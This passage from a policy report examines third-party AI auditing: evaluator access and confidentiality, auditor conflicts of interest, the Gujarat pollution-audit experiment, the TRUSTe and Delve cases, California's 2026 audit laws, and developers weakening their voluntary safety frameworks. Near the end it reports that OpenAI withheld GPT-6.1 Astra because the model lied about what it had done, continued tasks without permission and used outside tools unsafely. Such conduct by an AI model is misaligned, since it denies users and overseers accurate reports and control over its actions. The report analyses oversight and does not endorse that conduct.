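The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for such investigations at the time, and Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says board members and senior executives knew about these talks. Wang's case did not involve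 evaluators. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a leak to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true if the rules were changing as people worked. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The letter warns of this effect and asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

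The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November are clearer, though restrictive. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, but it can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

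There is a sensible reason to require confirmation, since an engineer may be wrong or repeating gossip. But an engineer who believes a manager skipped the biology test is unlikely to want the company to know about the conversation first. These rules protect employees with routine information better than those with bad news.

### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information from the public. Some of it could help people who want to misuse AI, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. A full record of the biology test might include the answers the company feared the model would give. A rival could save months by learning which training methods had failed.

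An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, which it called near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

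Most proposals let auditors see the material without taking it away. METR's staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices on its equipment, and OpenAI provides devices and workspace to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. They point out that companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and security testers access to their networks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to a description of its methods published in February (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

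These measures deal with theft and leaks better than with redaction. METR can't publish Anthropic's training data as evidence, however carefully it guards that data. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Transluce's agreement includes part of this arrangement. Its complete findings, including those about internal-only models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question OpenAI's executives about the findings, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

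## Who pays auditors and who checks them

OpenAI chose the four organisations that assess it, and Anthropic chose METR. Most companies that commission an audit also pay for it, and they can hire someone else next time. An auditor who reports bad news therefore risks losing the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, which removes part of this conflict of interest, but Anthropic still decides whether to give METR access again.

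Suppose the X-ray company pays its auditor $50,000 a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for another five years. The auditor then finds that the software misses 11% of pneumonias in patients over 80. If an honest report has a 40% chance of driving the company away, it costs the auditor an average of $100,000 in future fees. If outsiders expose only 2% of false reports, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $5 million to outweigh those fees. If they expose 20%, the penalty only has to exceed $500,000. If someone else chose and paid the auditor, an honest report would not cost the auditor any future fees.

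Few auditors are this calculating, and many would report the 11% whatever the consequences for them. It is hard to find out how many, because outsiders rarely have a second measurement to compare with the audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers took a second measurement in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

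Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). This was much less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

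The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
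4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

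Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Earlier research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made a large difference.

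About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that supported the study, puts the reduction at 28%. It describes a fall in both air and water pollution, but the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution. The average difference also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

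Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because a plant had reason to fear an honest audit only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator seldom took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases.

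Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. About three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new system did not change that share.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive experiment to show that randomly assigned auditors are more honest. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The complaint is fair about the direction of the result, but nobody could have predicted its size or known that emissions would fall. The complaint also applies to AI auditing, where companies mostly still choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement gulzar05 was surprised anyone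 allowed.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors face the same basic temptation, and an honest measurement can be just as bad for the client. Some AI audits would be easy to back-check. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same hiring data, or rerun the X-ray software on the same scans. Staff of New York's State Comptroller did something similar when they rechecked bias audits that the city had already reviewed. They found many more possible violations than the city had.

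Judgements about frontier models are harder to check in this way. METR was very unsure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and two honest teams could easily disagree about it. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the answer it thought the other expected.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. If auditors were drawn at random from four or five organisations, each would expect to audit the same developer again soon and might want to stay on good terms with it. Developers would also have to trust every organisation in the draw with their secrets.

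Expertise matters too. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied an Italian reform that randomly assigned auditors to municipalities. The municipalities' finances improved, and they improved most where the risk of a cosy relationship with the auditor had been highest. The improvement was also larger when the auditor had more expertise, so there may be a trade-off between unbiased auditors and well-informed ones. An AI scheme would need to draw from auditors who understand the type of system in question, since randomly assigning a hiring specialist to test the X-ray software would probably do more harm than good.

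The largest difference may be what happens after the audit. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. New York City cannot punish an employer under Local Law 144 for a bad impact ratio, so making auditors more honest there would have less effect on employers' behavior.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

Certifiers that depend on fees have a similar conflict of interest, and they can end up certifying untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that looked for untrustworthy sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so a visitor who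 knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

Economists call this *adverse selection*. A seal helps a dubious shop much more than a famous one, which customers already trust. If the certifier checks carefully, the dubious shop fails and the seal is informative, but otherwise dubious shops may be the most eager to buy it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* reports that the difference remained among complex commercial sites, and that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better. Edelman (2006) also noted that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

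TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Neither claim shows that the sites it approved were trustworthy. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified only privacy practices while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of problems, so a site could deserve the seal and still get a bad rating. Many visitors probably did not make that distinction. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Even by SiteAdvisor's ratings, about 95% of certified sites were fine.

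In 2014, the FTC alleged in a complaint that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified sites every year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped check. The case is unusual because the regulator pursued the certifier rather than a company displaying its seal. Visitors could not have discovered the problem themselves, because sites carried the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had rechecked them. Buyers who rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a similar difficulty because they do not see the yearly audits.

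### The allegations against Delve

Sometimes another company connects the client with the auditor. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and it introduces them to audit firms. Its clients have included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps. In July 2025, Delve raised $32 million from investors led by Insight Partners.

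In March 2026 an anonymous employee of a Delve client accused Delve of faking its clients' compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, says a spreadsheet open to anyone on the internet had exposed clients' confidential audit reports, and links to copies of them. Development Corporate, a consultancy, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports in which 99.8% contained identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors.

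If the copies are genuine, they show that most of the reports came from one template. They do not show that nobody tested the clients' security, because honest auditors also reuse standard wording. DeepDelver's more serious allegations are that:

- Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review took place.
- It gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened.
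- It let clients publish a web page listing security measures before they had done any of the work.
- More than 99% of its clients over six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which approved the reports without a real examination.

Accountants' rules require the auditor to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently. A report that Delve wrote and an accountant only signed would therefore not be a real audit, even if the client's security was good.

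Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, as Development Corporate also reports. File dates could help to settle the dispute, because a template can explain a blank form for board minutes, but a finished conclusion in a file older than the client's evidence would be hard to explain.

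DeepDelver is an unhappy customer writing anonymously, so the account calls for caution. But DeepDelver also makes the embarrassing admission that their own employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. The employer had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a test of its defences against hackers included. A client in this position wants a report quickly and cheaply and may not want a demanding auditor. The client's own customers have the most reason to want one, but they have no part in choosing the auditor.

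Some customers and investors have since left Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, the dictation company Wispr Flow and 11x, which makes AI sales agents, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, an early investor, reportedly asked Delve to leave its start-up programme. According to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, the request came hours after a second anonymous article accused Delve of taking another start-up's software, so the audits may not have been the only reason. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on faulty certificates may be legally liable.

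None of these consequences came from a public authority. Customers can leave on suspicion alone, but they cannot make the audit firms produce their working papers. A state accountancy board, which licenses accountants, is better placed to obtain them and find out whether anyone did the tests.

### How HireVue described its audit

A client can also mislead people with an honest audit. ORCAA's audit of HireVue's software for assessing job applicants examined ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had not examined the features that critics objected to most, including facial analysis and predictions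 of employee performance.

The X-ray company could do the same by commissioning an audit on patients aged 20 to 40 and telling hospitals that independent auditors had found its software accurate. The auditor's finding would be true, but it would cover only the patients the company had chosen. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not prevent this. Letting someone else set the scope would help more, as would giving the auditor a contractual right to correct the company in public.

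### Ways to make auditors more independent

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing its auditor. *Pooled funding*, in which companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, removes the company's control over the fee. A milder measure is to require payment in advance, so that a client cannot withhold the fee after an unfavourable result. New York's attorney general obtained an agreement of this kind from credit rating agencies in 2008. The client can still choose a different agency next time.

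Back-checks make a false report riskier for the auditor. They are fairly cheap because the second examiner repeats only a sample of the work. They may also affect auditors' work outside the sample. In Gujarat, auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients received a surprise visit.

A *cooling-off period* bars people from moving between an auditor and its client for a set time. It is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, and former employees from returning to judge a colleague's work. *Rotation* makes a company change its auditor after a few years. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for public companies in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep auditors honest, perhaps because each new auditor needed clients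 as much as the previous one.

Registration lets a regulator remove bad auditors from a list. An oversight board also supervises their work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit board. The board decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

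Duflo and colleagues argue that their reforms depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and do no more work. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of the measurements would have to skip some.

For common products such as hiring tools, the full set of Gujarat reforms seems practical. For frontier models, an oversight board with power to inspect auditors' work is probably more realistic, because there are too few evaluators for choosing them at random to achieve much. The board would need access to the developer's confidential records, or it would be in the same position as someone reading METR's redacted report.

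### California's 2026 laws

California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 sets up a public register and rules of conduct. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). Neither law requires a company to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell refers to "new audit requirements".

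AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably include a check on whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish, but might not include a test of how many pneumonias the X-ray software misses.

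To register, an auditor lists its qualifications and the laws it audits under, describes its procedures, and explains the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The law requires the auditor to assign people who together have the skills for the job, but it does not set an examination or minimum years of experience. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conflicts of interest forbid auditors to examine their own work, such as a control they designed for the client. A person may not work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this. An auditor could therefore give a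 client a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The requirements for the report itself are better. It must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and state whether the company has followed its own safety standards within that scope. It must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. A report like the one on HireVue would have to state its limits. But the auditor gives the report to the client and has no duty under this law to publish it or send it to the state. If the client exaggerates the findings in a press release, outsiders may have no report to check it against.

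Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency "may investigate" after receiving a report. It can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law does not require routine inspections. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 and received very few. A false AI audit could be harder to spot than an undisclosed hiring tool, because the client who sees the report may be happy with it.

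Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. The reports in the Delve dispute were also subject to accountants' professional standards, so this exemption works only if the board enforces those standards.

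The text of SB 813 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets an earlier deadline, 1 January 2028, for the agency to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control and report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

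The enacted law is much weaker than earlier versions. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a new state commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The legislature removed the commission and an older provision that would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Applicants now propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. Meeting the first of the five conditions, that the standard tracks what matters, therefore depends largely on the auditors and the agency's judgement of them. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

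California's rules have more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the one that worked:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The audited company |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate | Usually the audited company |
| Routine back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None required |
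| Who must receive the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The audited company |
| Main threat to a bad auditor | Loss of certification | Loss of certification, and lower pay in the second year | Removal from the register or loss of IVO status |

The comparison is a little harsh, because California has not finished writing its rules. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further rules on independence and competence, and the criteria for IVOs do not exist yet. The agency could make accepting back-checks a condition of designation for IVOs, but it cannot use SB 813 to make a developer hire an IVO.

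### Whether there are enough auditors

One objection to compulsory AI audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. If every large developer suddenly needed an audit, some would have to hire auditors who did not understand their models. Those auditors might check paperwork instead, because that is what they know how to do.

The usual argument is that requiring audits by law would create an auditing profession. People have little reason to train for work that no one has to buy, and an audit firm cannot plan its business around invitations that developers may withdraw. Gujarat's experience partly supports this. The state introduced India's first environmental audit scheme of this kind in 1996, and by 2009 it had dozens of certified audit firms, which offered to do more audits than an experiment there needed. In New York, Local Law 144 created work for firms that sell bias audits.

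But the auditors whom Gujarat's law created mostly competed to sell cheap, favourable reports. The legal duty produced enough auditors but left them with a strong incentive to please their clients. A state that makes audits compulsory would do better to start the back-checks at the same time, before firms that do careless audits drive out those that do careful ones.

The timing in the United States is not ideal. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while California's register does not open until 2029 and is not tied to any audit requirement. Regulators could ease the shortage by starting with the few largest developers and with claims that an auditor can check from records, such as whether a biology test took place before staff used the model. They could also pay to train auditors and lend them government specialists.

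The shortage of qualified auditors also increases the drawbacks of some remedies. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, so a strict cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates. California's 12-month rule is a reasonable compromise because it bars former employees only from auditing work they were recently responsible for. A 12-month ban on taking a job with a client after an audit would hurt recruitment more, since good researchers might avoid auditing altogether. A state could reduce this effect by applying the ban only to the people who lead an audit or sign its report.

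## Whether AI developers keep the safety standards they set themselves

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report whether a company has followed its own safety standards. Frontier developers wrote many of those standards voluntarily and can rewrite them.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises, which included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft, and publishing reports on what the models could do.

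In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to name the level of risk it would consider "intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. Most frameworks therefore contain if-then rules. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must have stronger security and filters in place before it goes further.

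Suppose the X-ray company promises to stop selling its software if the software misses more than 5% of pneumonias in any age group, and then measures a miss rate of 11% in patients over 80. The company can withdraw the software as promised, or break the promise and keep selling it. It can also interpret "age group" to mean children or adults, so that younger adults bring the average below 5%. Or it can raise the limit to 12%. Only the last option requires the company to have written the standard itself.

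### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever these showed that the company had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

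The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and the best scored two-thirds.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report faults, averaging 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got those points automatically because they did not make such models.

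These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero for it because it didn't disclose its practices, perhaps for good reason. A company could also earn a point while violating the spirit of the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

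Burnat and Davidson cite the results as consistent with a gap between companies' visible reporting and their underlying performance. That reads too much into the results, because Wang and colleagues measured only the visible reporting. No one scored the companies before they signed the commitments, so it is also hard to say whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

Wang and colleagues blame some of the low scores on the wording of the commitments. Some companies that promised to protect model weights mostly don't develop models. Others had to guess what "empowering trust and safety teams" meant. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done about each part of it.

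### Grades in 2026

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the most recent comparable scores in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers using 37 indicators in six areas, including testing and whistleblower protection. The table shows five of the nine companies.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
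|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in 2026) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |

The two columns of overall results measure different things, so a company with a high score in one and a C in the other has not necessarily got worse. Small changes between editions of the index also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

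The index has the same basic weakness as the White House scores. The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that kept all its promises could still lose marks.

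Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. It concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

A closer study of the frameworks helps to explain how companies can back away from their safety commitments without clearly breaking them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the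 low scores do not just reflect a young field.

The frameworks lost many points for vague wording. Some developers wrote that they "may consider" a pause, a promise they could hardly break, or that they would act "as appropriate". None defined the level of risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could properly verify.

### Four promises

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, drew attention to the lapse. xAI gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*.

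The new version that xAI published in August was weaker in some respects. The draft had committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. The draft had also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but the August version said only that it "may" notify them. In July, between the two versions, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), although the Seoul commitments included disclosing what a model can do and how people should not use it.

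xAI had company. The Midas Project (2025) found in February that most of the Seoul signatories, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. By December 2025 another four companies had signed, making 20, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 published frameworks. At least eight signatories therefore had none, ten months after the original deadline.

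In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, although it had promised at the White House to publish one with every major release that was more powerful than existing models. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, its AI division, said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Fortune (2025) found that Google had still not published it. OpenAI had also been late that year, publishing the report on its Deep Research product weeks after the launch. The White House pledge carried no penalty for late reports. It also did not specify how soon a report had to follow a release, so Google's answer was hard to refute. A late report is much less useful, because the public is already using the model by the time outsiders can question the tests.

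Google DeepMind also changed its thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make other dangers arrive sooner. Version 2.0 of its framework set this threshold at substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 replaced the example and the dates with "historical rates". An outside evaluator could try to measure a doubling, as METR did at Anthropic, but without a number the developer decides what counts as substantial.

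Version 3.0 also allowed Google DeepMind to justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models, and it no longer named the three councils that had shared responsibility for decisions. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for these changes, but they caution that a company may simplify its public document while improving what it does internally. However, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of its models inside the company.

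Anthropic weakened its commitments the most and explained the change best. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause whether or not Anthropic's competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what they do.

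The earlier version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic had to admit this and press the US government to act.

Anthropic published its reasoning at length, and Stelling and colleagues use it as an example of how to revise a framework openly. But one of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These judgements can both be right, because Anthropic was open about the change, but it is now much harder to say what would oblige it to stop. Its framework still received the best grade among the nine companies.

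### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

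OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before launch, although no regulator had ordered it to. This is good evidence that a developer's own standards can lead it to make sacrifices.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had other new models to sell. An assistant that lies about its work and uses apps without permission is also a bad product, and customers would have noticed. The cancellation also followed a summer of reports about AI systems out of control, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's stated reason may still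 be true, but these circumstances make it hard to predict what the company would do when safety and sales conflict.

Outsiders could verify that OpenAI had not released the model, but they had to take its word for most of the rest, including the test results and who made the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the quoted phrase to the company. Jain's comparison with the previous model explains why OpenAI was worried, but not where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. If OpenAI had not set the bar beforehand, it could have set a lower one for the same model in a more difficult quarter.

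A company that withholds a model from customers can still let its own staff use it. Jain said OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute reported that, by OpenAI's own account, outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI would be better placed than the public to check whether this has changed.

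### Learning or escape

Developers have to revise their frameworks because they wrote the first ones before they knew which dangerous abilities would appear or how to measure them. A threshold may turn out to depend on a test that measures the wrong thing. If the X-ray company learned that doctors had mislabelled the scans behind its 5% limit, it would be foolish to keep using those scans. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allow a company to change its approach as the science develops, if it explains why in public updates. A company that revises its framework without explaining why has therefore broken its commitment.

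Competition is another argument for flexibility. If a careful developer stops while others continue, a less careful one may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage against rivals with weaker safeguards.

This argument becomes dangerous when every company adopts it, even though it is reasonable for one. Suppose two developers start with equal risk and take turns revising their safeguards, and each allows itself to pose up to 10% more risk than the other. After ten revisions that use the full allowance, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, and neither has broken its rule. These numbers are invented, but Stelling and colleagues found clauses that measure risk relative to competitors in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. A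 developer could reduce the problem by stating in advance which competitor's conduct would release it from a promise, who would decide that this had happened, and how far it could then weaken its safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. It can help a developer learn to manage risk, in which case vague plans and frequent revisions may be sensible. It can also let outsiders hold the developer to account, which requires specific promises that stay in place long enough for someone to check them. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning. This becomes a problem when a company treats its framework as a working draft but presents it to the public as a guarantee.

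An outsider who sees only the old and new versions of a company's safety standards often cannot tell whether the company changed them because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid an inconvenient rule.

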